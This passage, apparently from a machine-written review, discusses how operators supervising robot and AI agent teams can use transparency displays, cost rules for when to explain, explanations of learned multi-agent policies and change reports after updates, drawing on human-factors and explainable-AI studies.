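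An aid could do this automatically. Li and colleagues built one that regularly resets its confidence threshold to whichever value would have predicted the player's recent choices most accurately. Accuracy would be a poor target for a fault alarm, however, because if only 1% of checks involve a fault, an alarm that never sounds is 99% accurate. The automatic adjustment should instead minimise the total harm from misses and false alarms.

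Operators may set the threshold poorly if they adjust it themselves. Botzer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the threshold for a system that flagged faulty products. All the students knew the fault rate and the payoffs, but their settings were not optimal. The best settings came from students who could also see how likely a product was to be faulty when the system flagged it and when it did not. After an update, an aid could therefore propose a new threshold and show the operator how many alarms to expect per hour, how many of them would be genuine and how many faults the system would probably miss.

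## Balance understanding the agents against time to intervene

Once an alarm or a ranking has directed the operator to an agent, the operator has to decide how much to find out before acting. For example, if a delivery robot stops in a hospital corridor, reading why it stopped takes several seconds, during which it blocks the corridor and other robots may need help. But an operator who skips the explanation may send the robot back to the obstacle that stopped it.

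Learning how the agents behave involves a similar trade-off over a longer period. It takes time now but may make later interventions faster and better, as long as the agents still behave the same way by then.

### Three levels of transparency

Researchers often use the situation-awareness-based transparency model to describe how much an interface shows about an agent. Chen, Procci and colleagues set out the model in a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory. The model's three levels resemble the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting).

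| Level | What the interface shows | Example for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | What the agent is trying to do, its current state and its planned action | "Going to ward 4 by the east corridor" |
| 2. Reasons | Why it chose that action | "Beds are blocking the main corridor" |
| 3. Projected outcomes | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Arriving in 6 minutes, or 10 if the lift is busy" |

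The levels build on each other, so a display at the third level normally includes the first two. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) summarises earlier reviews that found research teams interpreted the levels differently, which may explain some of the teams' conflicting results. Before relying on a finding about "high transparency", a designer should check what the display in that study showed.

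### What transparency does for accuracy

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, about half of them military, and grouped them by what participants had to do.

| The operator's task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject an agent's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions and no change in workload, but mixed effects on speed |
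| Supervise agents and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance, with equal or better situation awareness and lower workload |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear, because only one experiment measured performance |

Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other they had more text to read. This is encouraging, but some experiments had as few as 10 participants, and 12 of the 17 tested people who were not experts in the job.

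One of the exceptions involved licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Skraaning and Jamieson first displayed the automation's activities beside the components it controlled and added spoken messages. Operators responded faster to problems and detected more deviations in the process. In a later experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. Operators with these displays detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often.

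Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest in their review that the operators struggled to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the extra displays drew their attention. The agent's role changed along with the displays, so the comparison can't show that the layout caused the problem. Still, it gives a designer with ten agents a reason to put explanations beside each agent on the main map rather than in ten separate windows.

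*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives more precise figures for one kind of decision, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles. In the experiment, 131 students made this choice for each of 200 missions, with an aid that recommended the wrong vehicle 25% of the time. The task was a version of the one Gegoff and colleagues later used to separate recommendations from information.

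For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and how it had adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
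| Ability to tell the better vehicle (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.67 s | 10.68 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.52 | 4.24 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for rejecting bad advice. In 100 missions with 75 good recommendations and 25 bad ones, the percentages amount to about 82.5 correct decisions with low transparency and 86.5 with high. Nearly all the extra correct decisions came from accepting good advice. If following bad advice is a worse mistake than rejecting good advice, the fuller display helped less than the overall accuracy suggests.

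About half the participants also saw the aid labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident on each mission. The researchers had explained that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate, but they made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

When advice was labeled highly confident, people accepted 91% of the good advice and rejected 64% of the bad. When it was labeled somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the good advice and rejected 74% of the bad. The labels changed how willing people were to agree with the aid, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. They also didn't show which part of the calculation might be wrong.

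An aid's track record also affects how people use its advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that gave correct advice on either 65% or 90% of missions. Showing how the aid had calculated its scores made decisions faster and more accurate. It also meant that people were no longer more likely to reject good advice when it came from the less reliable aid. They were still more likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable one, probably because people check an aid less when it is usually right.

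Telling people to check more carefully may not help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in an aid was inappropriate received messages telling them to take their time and check the display. The messages did not improve accuracy, but greater transparency did. This could become a problem as agents learn, because operators may stop reading an improved agent's explanations and miss its remaining mistakes.

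### When time is short

Reading an explanation is harder under time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to choose each vehicle. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from time pressure. In the 2024 experiment, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit probably left many people little time to check the aid's reasoning.

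Professionals can also need extra time. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The 16 traffic situations were either simple or complex, and four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

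More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. Complex traffic also slowed them down at every level of transparency. Still, the extra information enabled them to understand the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. The researchers advise caution about using such displays when time is critical.

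### Why the results on time differ

One reason is that the experiments timed different things. The vehicle experiment measured how long people took to make a correct choice. Without help, they had to adjust and compare several scores. The fuller display showed the results of those steps, so it could save them some of the work. The navigation experiment measured how long people took to understand what the system had decided. For that, the reasoning was extra material, even if it would help the navigator judge the decision afterwards.

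An explanation is more likely to save time if it replaces work the operator would otherwise have to do. If a robot is stuck, for example, outlining the obstacle in its camera view could save the operator from searching the video for it. A paragraph about how the planner weighs obstacles would probably add reading time.

Practice also affects how much transparency helps. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had 88 students complete three blocks of 50 missions, with a different arrangement for transparency in each block. In the first block, people with high transparency were no faster or more accurate than people with low transparency. In the third, they were better at telling which vehicle to choose (d = 0.60) and faster (d = 0.66), both medium-sized effects. The third-block comparison was between different groups of people, all of whom had already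 practised the task. If an update changes what an explanation means, operators may lose some of this benefit and have to practise again.

People may also save some of this time by checking less. The same researchers pooled six of their experiments and found that high transparency sped up correct decisions and lowered workload. It also made people more inclined to agree with the aid, but no better at rejecting bad advice. The times cover only correct decisions, most of which involved accepting good advice, so they are little help in estimating how long it takes to catch a mistake.

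These vehicle experiments presented one decision at a time, so participants didn't have to worry that another agent was getting into trouble while they read. When an operator supervises several agents, even an explanation that speeds up one decision competes for attention with the rest of the team.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

A designer could start with a simple display and let the operator open the details when they seem useful. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments. Participants opened the fuller display on 43% of missions in the experiment with 88 students and on 39% in an earlier one with 73. They were no more accurate when they had this choice than when they were given only the simple display or only the fuller one.

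In the first experiment, people rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. They tended to open the details for missions they found harder. Those missions had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, while the others averaged 3.9. But people paid little attention to the consequences of a mistake. They opened the details on 40% of high-risk missions, where an error cost them more of their bonus, and on 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not significant.

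Some people never opened the details (12 of the 73 students and 21 of the 88), even though opening them caused no delay and little clutter. In the first experiment, but not the second, workload was also higher when people had to choose.

These results don't rule out optional explanations. Even when the fuller display was always on, it did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either experiment, so letting people choose it could not have helped much. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who requested information as needed decided faster than people who had to go through all of it in a fixed order, with similar accuracy. A sensible compromise would be to leave details closed for routine decisions and open them automatically when a mistake would be serious and there is time to read. Operators could then save time on most decisions without judging the risk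 of every one.

### Does a mental model improve performance?

The transparency experiments mostly tested information about the decision at hand. A mental model should help by letting an operator predict an agent's behaviour without needing an explanation each time. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested whether knowing how two AI agents worked together improved a person's decisions.

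Eighty people recruited online had to place food and a generator on a map of a storm-hit city. One agent suggested where to put the food and another suggested where to put the generator, and each was right half the time. Each agent also combined information about flooding and no-go areas into a summary map. Participants could follow the suggestions or choose their own locations, and their score depended on how useful their final choices were.

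For half the participants, the agents processed the information in the same way and produced identical summary maps. Both maps were wrong on six of the 12 tasks, so these participants had no correct map to use on those six. For the other half, the agents could produce conflicting maps, so a participant who noticed the conflict could work out which map to use. Within each half, 20 people received an explanation of how the agents behaved and 20 did not.

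| | Agents produced the same map | Agents could produce conflicting maps |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | No detectable effect of the explanation | People without the explanation scored higher (p < 0.01) |
| Decision time | Shorter with the explanation | Shorter with the explanation |
| Information opened | Less with the explanation | Less with the explanation |
| Agreement with the agents | Higher with the explanation | Higher with the explanation |

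A correct mental model therefore saved time but did not improve average decisions, and people who had one did worse when the agents conflicted. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the model gave people an "illusion of understanding" at first, while people without one noticed the inconsistencies and checked more carefully.

They also emphasise that people with the model improved over the 12 tasks. With conflicting agents, their scores rose by about 1.03 points per task on a 100-point scale, which was statistically significant. Scores without the model rose by 0.57 points per task, which was not. But both estimates have a margin of about 0.4 points, and the researchers do not report a direct test of the difference. The experiment suggests that the model might help over a longer period, but it was too short to establish that.

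The speed advantage could matter more to someone supervising a large team. People in this experiment had nothing else to do with the time they saved, but an operator with ten robots could use it to help another robot. That extra help might outweigh a slightly worse decision, though the experiment can't show whether it would.

It also tested a narrow kind of mental model. The instructions covered the agents' errors and how the agents processed shared information, and the agents did not learn. Narayanan and Feigh cite more favourable evidence from Kulesza and colleagues, who found that people who better understood a recommender system were better at getting it to work as they wanted. Understanding may be particularly useful when the operator can correct how an agent behaves, as well as accept or reject its suggestions.

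When a detailed mental model is hard to teach, a designer can try to make the agents more predictable. When the two agents behaved consistently, people who received no explanation took 1.74 seconds less with each successive task. Reducing unnecessary variation between agents could therefore save some briefing time.

### A rule for one decision

A designer can compare what an explanation adds to the quality of a decision with what the delay costs:

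explain if (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) × cost of an error > reading time × cost of each second of delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an explanation takes 8 seconds to read and raises the chance of a correct decision from 70% to 85%, and that each wrong decision loses 100 seconds of robot time. The better decisions save an average of 0.15 × 100 = 15 seconds. If each second of delay loses 1 second of robot time, reading loses 8 seconds, so the explanation is worth showing. If each second of delay loses 3 seconds, reading loses 24, and the operator should act without the explanation.

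The harm from delay can rise in this way when a stopped robot blocks two others. The estimate should also include harm to any other agents that wait while the operator reads. With the figures above, the explanation stops being worthwhile when delay causes more than 15 / 8, or about 1.9, units of harm per second. But an explanation can still be worthwhile in an urgent situation. If an error caused 200 units of harm, the gain would be 30, enough to justify the delay even at 3 units per second.

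A shorter explanation may be the best option. Suppose one takes 3 seconds and raises accuracy to 80%, for an expected gain of 10 units. If each second of delay subtracts 1 unit, its net benefit is 7, the same as for the longer explanation. If each second subtracts 3 units, the short explanation still has a net benefit of 1, while the long one has a net loss of 9.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) approach this choice mathematically in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They use the information bottleneck, a method for compressing information while keeping as much as possible of what is relevant. When a robot stops, for example, "blocked by a bed" might be enough for the operator to choose a new route without seeing every sensor reading behind it.

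The gain in accuracy has to be measured with real users. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it can improve a particular decision, and distinguishes three measures. The first is the best performance anyone could achieve with the explanation. The second is how far people fall short of that performance without it. The third is how much the explanation actually improves people's decisions.

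In the example, a perfect reader might reach 95% with the 8-second explanation, a possible gain of 25 percentage points over the operators' usual 70%. If operators reach only 85%, the designer should use the actual gain of 15 points in the rule. A large gap between possible and actual gains suggests that people are missing something in the explanation, so redesigning it may help more than adding information.

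Average accuracy is not enough to evaluate a decision aid when some errors are worse than others. Suppose rejecting good advice causes 10 units of harm and accepting bad advice causes 200. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, greater transparency prevented nearly four wrongful rejections per 100 missions, or about 38 units of harm. The one-point improvement in rejecting bad advice would prevent 0.25 wrongful acceptances per 100 missions, or 50 units of harm, if it were real, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. A designer who used average accuracy and assigned 200 units of harm to every error would calculate that transparency prevented 800 units.

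Finally, the rule assumes that the operator has time to act on what they read. If a robot will reach a staircase in 10 seconds, an explanation that takes 8 seconds to read leaves only 2 seconds to choose and send a command. In that case, the aid should stop the robot first, if that is safe, and explain afterwards.

### When learning pays for itself

Some knowledge is useful for many decisions. If a short briefing makes each later intervention faster, it pays for itself in time when

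time saved per intervention × interventions before the behaviour changes > time spent learning

Suppose a 60-second briefing saves the operator 4 seconds per intervention. It breaks even after 15 interventions. If the agent's behaviour changes every 10 interventions and the operator needs a new briefing each time, each briefing takes 60 seconds and saves only 40, so time savings alone don't justify it.

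Better decisions could still justify the extra time. If each second counts as a loss of 1 unit and each error as a loss of 100, the extra time adds up to a loss of 20 units over 10 interventions. Improving accuracy by an average of two percentage points would offset that loss, because 10 × 0.02 × 100 = 20.

The number of agents also affects the result. Suppose each robot needs help once every 10 minutes. An operator with one robot would need 150 minutes to reach 15 interventions, but an operator with 10 robots that behave alike would need only 15 minutes. If the robots have learned to behave differently, knowledge about one may not apply to another, and the operator takes longer to recover the time spent on the briefing. Letting each robot learn separately therefore has a drawback for the operator, even if every robot becomes better at its own job.

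Some old knowledge can remain useful after an update. The operator is 20 seconds behind after the first 10 interventions. If a 20-second briefing on the changes is then enough to keep saving 4 seconds per intervention, the next 10 interventions save 40 seconds, or 20 after subtracting the briefing. The operator breaks even after 20 interventions and gains time from then on. This assumes that the operator knows when to replace the old knowledge. An operator who doesn't could make confident mistakes, as players did in Bansal and colleagues' game when an update introduced new errors.

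The timing of the learning also matters. If a second during the mission is worth three times as much as a second beforehand, each intervention saves the equivalent of 12 seconds of preparation. The 60-second briefing then breaks even after 5 interventions instead of 15, so it is worthwhile even if the agents' behaviour changes every 10 interventions.

### Formal models of when to explain

Researchers working with David Garlan at Carnegie Mellon University have built these considerations into systems that adapt while they run. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) considers an operator who supervises such a system and can override its decisions. It describes each explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its cost.

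Their method uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely different outcomes are in a mathematical model of a system. The method can compare the expected overall result with and without an explanation, and recommend explaining only if that improves the result. The one-decision rule above is a much simpler version of this comparison.

The model also allows for an operator stepping in and judging badly. Suppose an agent's decisions are right 90% of the time and an explanation prompts the operator to override some of them. If the final decisions are right only 85% of the time, the explanation has made things worse, even without counting the delay.

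*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) treats explaining as one possible step in a longer plan, used to prepare the operator to do part of the work. Its example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with traffic. An explanation may help the operator respond to the attack, but it also delays the response. Planning several steps ahead lets the system weigh this early delay against a more effective action later.

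The same approach can help decide when to warn the operator that work is coming. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) models notifications that give the operator time to understand a task before it starts, using an example in which people and robots deliver goods. If a robot will need help at a loading dock in 30 seconds, an early notification could let the operator study the area while the robot is still moving. It could also interrupt more urgent work, so the aid has to weigh that disruption against the benefit of preparing.

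These models can handle more possibilities than the two simple rules, but they need realistic estimates of how operators respond. Those estimates are difficult to make because, as the transparency experiments show, the same display can affect operators differently if they are new, rushed or used to a reliable aid. A designer could start with the simple rules, measure their effects in a realistic trial, and use a more detailed model if the best choice depends on what happens several steps later.

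### What to teach, show and leave for review

Designers can find out what operators need to know by studying how they make decisions now. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes observations and interviews with 11 navigators, followed by design workshops with five, as part of the research behind the navigation experiment. Such studies can show which facts operators use repeatedly, which they need only in particular situations and which they rarely need while working.

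**Before the mission,** operators should learn agent behaviour that is stable, comes up often or applies to many agents. Team MARBLE's operator, for example, needed to know that the robots' planner could not handle dense fog. Working that out during a mission each time a robot entered fog would be inefficient. The briefing should include situations where the agents fail or disagree, and the operator should practise handling them. Narayanan and Feigh's results suggest that only telling people how agents behave can make them check less, at least at first.

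During the mission, the decision aid should keep each agent's current goal visible, because the operator needs it to notice when something is wrong. It should add the agent's reason when that could change what the operator does, and the projected outcome when the operator has a choice to make. For a robot waiting at a lift, "lift busy, about 40 seconds" would often be enough. If the operator can safely pause the robot, there is more time to read a longer explanation.

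Some explanations can come shortly after the action they explain. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) distinguishes real-time explanations, which accompany the behaviour, from post-action explanations, which arrive after a short delay but are still useful. For example, a robot could swerve to avoid a person and explain why a few seconds later, in time for the operator to decide whether to change its route.

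For later review, the decision aid should save the full sequence of decisions, the alternatives an agent considered and the data behind them. Teams can use these records to investigate incidents or find patterns across missions. If operators keep looking up the same reason after missions, it probably belongs in the next briefing or on the live display.

The contents of each group will change. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) notes that experienced users may want to hide some explanations, and that a system's explanations need updating when the system learns or receives new software. An operator who hid the explanation for a familiar manoeuvre should therefore see it again if an update changes when or why the robot performs that manoeuvre.

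## Explain learned behaviour and report when it changes

A designer can explain why a programmed robot waited at a door by looking up the rule that made it wait. A robot trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to good results, instead follows a policy that links each situation to an action. The policy is usually stored in a neural network that nobody can read directly, so the designer has to infer an explanation from the agents' behaviour or from values inside the network. When an update changes the policy, the designer also has to find out what changed and tell the operator.

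### Four ways to describe a learned team

| Method | Input | Output | What an operator could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy summary | Recorded runs and a list of tasks | The usual order of tasks and the agents that do each one | See which agent is free to help elsewhere |
| Answer to a question | Recorded runs and the question | The conditions under which agents do a task | Supply a missing condition |
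| Abstracted strategy | The recorded actions of every agent | A short sequence of moves | Notice when a run departs from the usual sequence |
| Internal analysis | Values from inside the agents' software | Predictions, priorities or signs of coordination | Find an agent that is acting on a wrong prediction |

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes a way to summarise learned policies, using the example of a simulated rescue team with one drone and two ground robots. The designer first lists yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. The software groups recorded situations that have the same features and counts how often each group leads to another. In the example, this produced 63 groups and 577 links between them, which is too many to read, so the software finds the most probable route from start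 to finish and keeps only the moments when robots complete a task.

The result is a chart with three steps. The drone and ground robot 2 rescue the victim, then the two ground robots remove an obstacle, and then the drone puts out a fire. An operator could see from the chart that ground robot 1 is free until the rescue is over. But the most probable route may still be unlikely. If the team had an 80% chance of following each of seven links, it would complete the whole route in 21% of runs.

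When each robot acts only on its own observations, the order of some tasks may be unknown. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) handles this with a Hasse diagram, which has arrows only between tasks whose order is known. Suppose robot 1 does task A and then task C, while robot 2 does task B and then helps with C. The diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C, but none between A and B.

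The diagram provably preserves the order in which each robot did its tasks during one run, but the next run may be different. In a simulated rescue with nine agents, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. A designer should therefore show several common plans and how often each occurs.

The same researchers' software also answers questions such as "Why don't robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle?" It finds the shortest combination of features that distinguishes the situation in question from recorded situations in which the robots do the task, then uses a template to turn the result into a sentence. In one example, the answer is that neither robot has detected the obstacle, so an operator could steer both robots towards it.

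Designers can restrict the search to relevant agents and features. Without this filter, the software's answer to "When does the drone rescue the victim?" included an irrelevant detail about whether a ground robot had detected the fire. The software answered a "when" question about 19 warehouse robots in under four seconds with the filter, but failed to finish within an hour without it.

The 2025 version uses "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for tasks whose order is unknown. In a warehouse simulation with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions were labelled "may", which wouldn't help an operator. The answers also describe patterns in recorded runs, so meeting a condition doesn't guarantee that the robots will act. If robots usually recharged before clearing obstacles, recharging could appear as a condition even if it had no effect on whether they cleared them.

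Operators may also want to know whether a different plan would work. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) describes software that explains why a proposed order of tasks is not feasible. In its user study, people read why one alternative plan would fail and then judged whether another was feasible. An operator could use these explanations to revise a plan before sending it to the robots.

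**Abstracted strategies.** *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) summarises what a team does in the video game StarCraft. A separate neural network stores all the team's actions as episodes and generalises them across agents and over time. The software then selects significant events and removes repeats. It reduced one winning game from 254 time steps to 26 lines. In part of the sequence, four tanks move north and then attack four enemies one after another.

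An operator who knew this sequence could notice that the tanks had skipped an attack and look for the cause, but the sequence would not explain why they skipped it.

Some agents make predictions that the software can display. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) describes a StarCraft agent that looks two steps ahead and estimates its chance of winning after each possible purchase. The paper's tool shows these estimates as a tree. In one case, two purchases differed by a single Marine, the weakest unit in the game, but the agent gave one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. A reviewer could report this as a probable fault in the agent's predictions.

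The researchers designed the tool for review after a game, but an operator could use part of it during a task. At one point, the agent expected its opponent to buy one unit of a certain type, and the opponent bought nine of another. An aid could raise an alarm when an agent's prediction is this wrong.

Kitware's *MIXTAPE* tool looks for coordination by comparing activity inside the agents' neural networks. It also divides each agent's reward into parts, such as fighting and reaching a destination, so a user can see which goal the agent favours. An operator who saw a team favouring fighting over reaching its destination could restate the priority. Similar network activity is weaker evidence, since two agents may respond alike only because they see the same thing.

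### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the agent does and why. It is useful if it helps the operator make better decisions. A designer has to test these separately, because a faithful explanation can still be unreadable, and being clear doesn't make an explanation correct.

Boggess and colleagues describe their 2022 explanation method as independent of the agents' inner workings and based on samples of the agents' behaviour. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) concludes that people can rely on these explanations because they come directly from the module that generates the behaviour, which seems too strong. Every link in the model comes from at least one observed decision, but the model leaves out anything the samples missed. If a team does something dangerous in 1% of runs, 100 recorded runs have a 37% chance of missing it.

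A designer can check whether an explanation is faithful by using it to predict what the agents will do in new runs and counting the errors. These runs should include the conditions in which operators usually intervene, because an explanation that predicts behaviour well in ordinary traffic may predict it poorly when a corridor is blocked.

Several user studies tested whether people could answer questions about a team with an explanation in front of them:

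| Study | People | Compared with | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022, summaries | 116 | An animation of the most probable route | 1.8 against 0.9 out of 2 |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022, answers | 116 | Answers without the relevance filter | 5.2 against 2.3 out of 6 |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2025, summaries | 20 | A separate chart for each robot | 4.25 against 3.1 out of 6 |
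| Boggess and colleagues, 2025, answers | 21 | Answers worked out robot by robot | More correct for all three kinds of question |

The first comparison shows why the two tests need to be separate. The chart and the animation both showed the most likely route, but people answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart. They rated the chart as more complete, but their ratings of how well each helped them understand the team did not differ significantly. In the 2025 studies, people using the new explanations were no slower to answer.

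These are large improvements, although the 2022 analysis appears to treat every answer as independent when each person gave several. The bigger limitation is that participants, who were recruited through university mailing lists, only answered questions about a map or chart. They did not have to supervise a moving team, decide when to ask for an explanation, or intervene.

Other studies measured people's opinions of explanations. In the StarCraft study, Wai and colleagues report that overall agreement that the explanations were good was 86.67% in a simple scenario and 83.33% in a harder one. An older study with 82 participants, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), found that people preferred explanations of an agent's overall policy to explanations of its next action. Neither result shows that the explanations helped people predict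 or correct an agent.

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a better way to compare written summaries with video highlights. Participants said which kind they preferred, then tried to match summaries to the right agents. The matching task can reveal summaries that people like but that don't help them tell agents apart.

### When a better agent makes a worse team

Even a faithful and useful explanation can become wrong after an update. Bansal and colleagues found that an update's new errors can outweigh its gain in accuracy. In their example, a doctor has learned to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the system's overall accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its errors are now on those patients, so the doctor trusts it in the cases it gets wrong.

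They call an update compatible if the new version is still right wherever the user correctly trusted the old one. Since developers rarely know what each user trusts, the researchers also define a score that depends only on the two versions:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 85, but both are right in only 70. The score is 70 / 80, or 87.5%. The update fixes 15 errors and introduces 10 new ones. Those 10 matter most to the operator because he or she may have stopped checking such cases.

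Developers can reduce new errors by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + weight × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger weight makes the new version more compatible. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by fitting updates to individual users. Personalized updates would be awkward for operators who share a fleet, because a robot might behave differently after each change of shift.

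The word "compatible" can also refer to stored data. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) concerns models whose new outputs still work with stored data from an older model. A designer who reads that an update is backward compatible should ask whether it is compatible with stored data or with what operators expect.

Some changes are unavoidable, so operators need to hear about them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* warns that people may take longer to adapt when they cannot tell how a system's reasoning has changed. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends this concern beyond retrained models to other system changes that affect a model. It argues that people need access to the relevant changes in a form they are likely to understand and use. Operators therefore need more than a list of software version numbers.

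### How to write a change report

A change report should tell the operator which old habits no longer work. A designer can prepare one in four steps.

1. **Choose fixed test situations.** Include common jobs, rare dangerous ones and situations in which operators have intervened before. Run the old and new versions several times from the same starting points, because agents may vary from run to run. A change from nine left turns in ten runs to two is probably real, but a change from six to five could easily be chance.
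2. **Find the differences.** *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes an algorithm that simulates two agents in parallel and records situations in which they would choose different actions. For a team, the designer should also compare the order of tasks, who does each one and how long each agent can run unattended.
3. **Select the differences that would alter an intervention.** Keep a difference if the operator should now help another agent, step in at a different time or give a different command. Put the most frequent and costly ones first.
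4. **Show before and after.** Play the two versions side by side from the same starting point, and state the new action the operator should take.

*Assessing Policy Updates* tested which situations to show people when an agent's policy changes. 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the software chose a new policy that best matched the person's corrections. One group received only a notice of the update. The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side, then accepted or rejected the update. Depending on the group, the comparison used the same board as before, a random board or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

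When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the same board. Seeing the same board was better for judging improvement on that board. When the new policy was better overall, 89.8% of people who saw the same board chose the better policy for it, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the most different one. People were about equally satisfied with both, so asking which they liked would not have revealed the difference.

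A report should therefore replay the situation that prompted the update and add one where the old and new versions differ most. It should also include how often each change occurs, because the situation with the largest difference may be rare. The experiment involved one simulated agent and no expert operators. The researchers also had a known score for ranking the boards, and choosing that score may be the hardest part for a real team.

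A report of a change can leave out behaviour that stayed the same. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compares complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of only how it differs from a policy the user already knows. Describing only the differences suits an experienced operator after a small update, but a new operator needs the full description.

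If agents learn continuously, the designer should compare the current version with the one the operator last learned about. Comparing it only with yesterday's version could miss a large change that built up in small steps.

### An example with two robots that swap roles

Suppose two robots search a damaged building. Robot 1 explores rooms while robot 2 waits at a junction and relays the radio signal. The operator has learned to move robot 2 back to the junction when the signal drops. An update then cuts the average mission from 10 minutes to 9, partly by having the robots swap roles.

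The designer runs each version five times in 20 fixed situations, for 100 runs per version. The results, with invented numbers, are:

| What changed | Old version | New version | Does it alter an intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which robot relays the signal | Robot 2 in 92 runs | Robot 1 in 85 runs | Yes, the operator should move robot 1 when the signal drops |
| Which robot gets stuck on rubble more often | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Yes, the operator should check robot 2 more often |
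| First turn at an open junction | Left in 48 runs | Left in 71 runs | No |

The change in turning is probably real, but the operator doesn't need to know about it. The swap matters because the operator's old habit now takes robot 2 away from its search without restoring the signal. If the operator made this mistake twice in a mission and lost two minutes each time, the four minutes lost would outweigh the one minute the update saved.

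The designer then looks at the 15 runs in which robot 2 still relayed the signal. In all of them, robot 1 had started with less than 30% battery. The entry in the change report could be:

> **Robots 1 and 2 have swapped roles.** Robot 1 now usually relays the signal, which robot 2 used to do. If the signal drops, move robot 1 back to the junction. Check robot 2 more often for rubble. The old roles still apply if robot 1 starts below 30% battery.

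Two short videos below it would show the old and new versions losing the signal in the same place, and the correct intervention for each.

Bansal and colleagues' score could miss this problem. If "right" means that the team completed its search, and both versions did so in every situation, the score would be 100%. A policy summary would show the swap, because the names beside the tasks would change even if the tasks stayed in the same order.

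If the robots are identical, the designer might also avoid some of the relearning by labelling them "Relay" and "Search" instead of 1 and 2. The operator would then move "Relay" when the signal drops, whichever robot that is. The labels would have to follow the robots' roles during the mission, and the operator would still need a warning before a swap.

### Explanations in self-adaptive systems

Self-adaptive systems change their own behaviour as conditions change. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that uses counterfactuals to explain the decisions of reinforcement learning agents in these systems. A counterfactual is a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. If an agent sends bikes to station 4, for example, the explanation might be that it would have sent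 them to station 3 if station 4 had been fuller.

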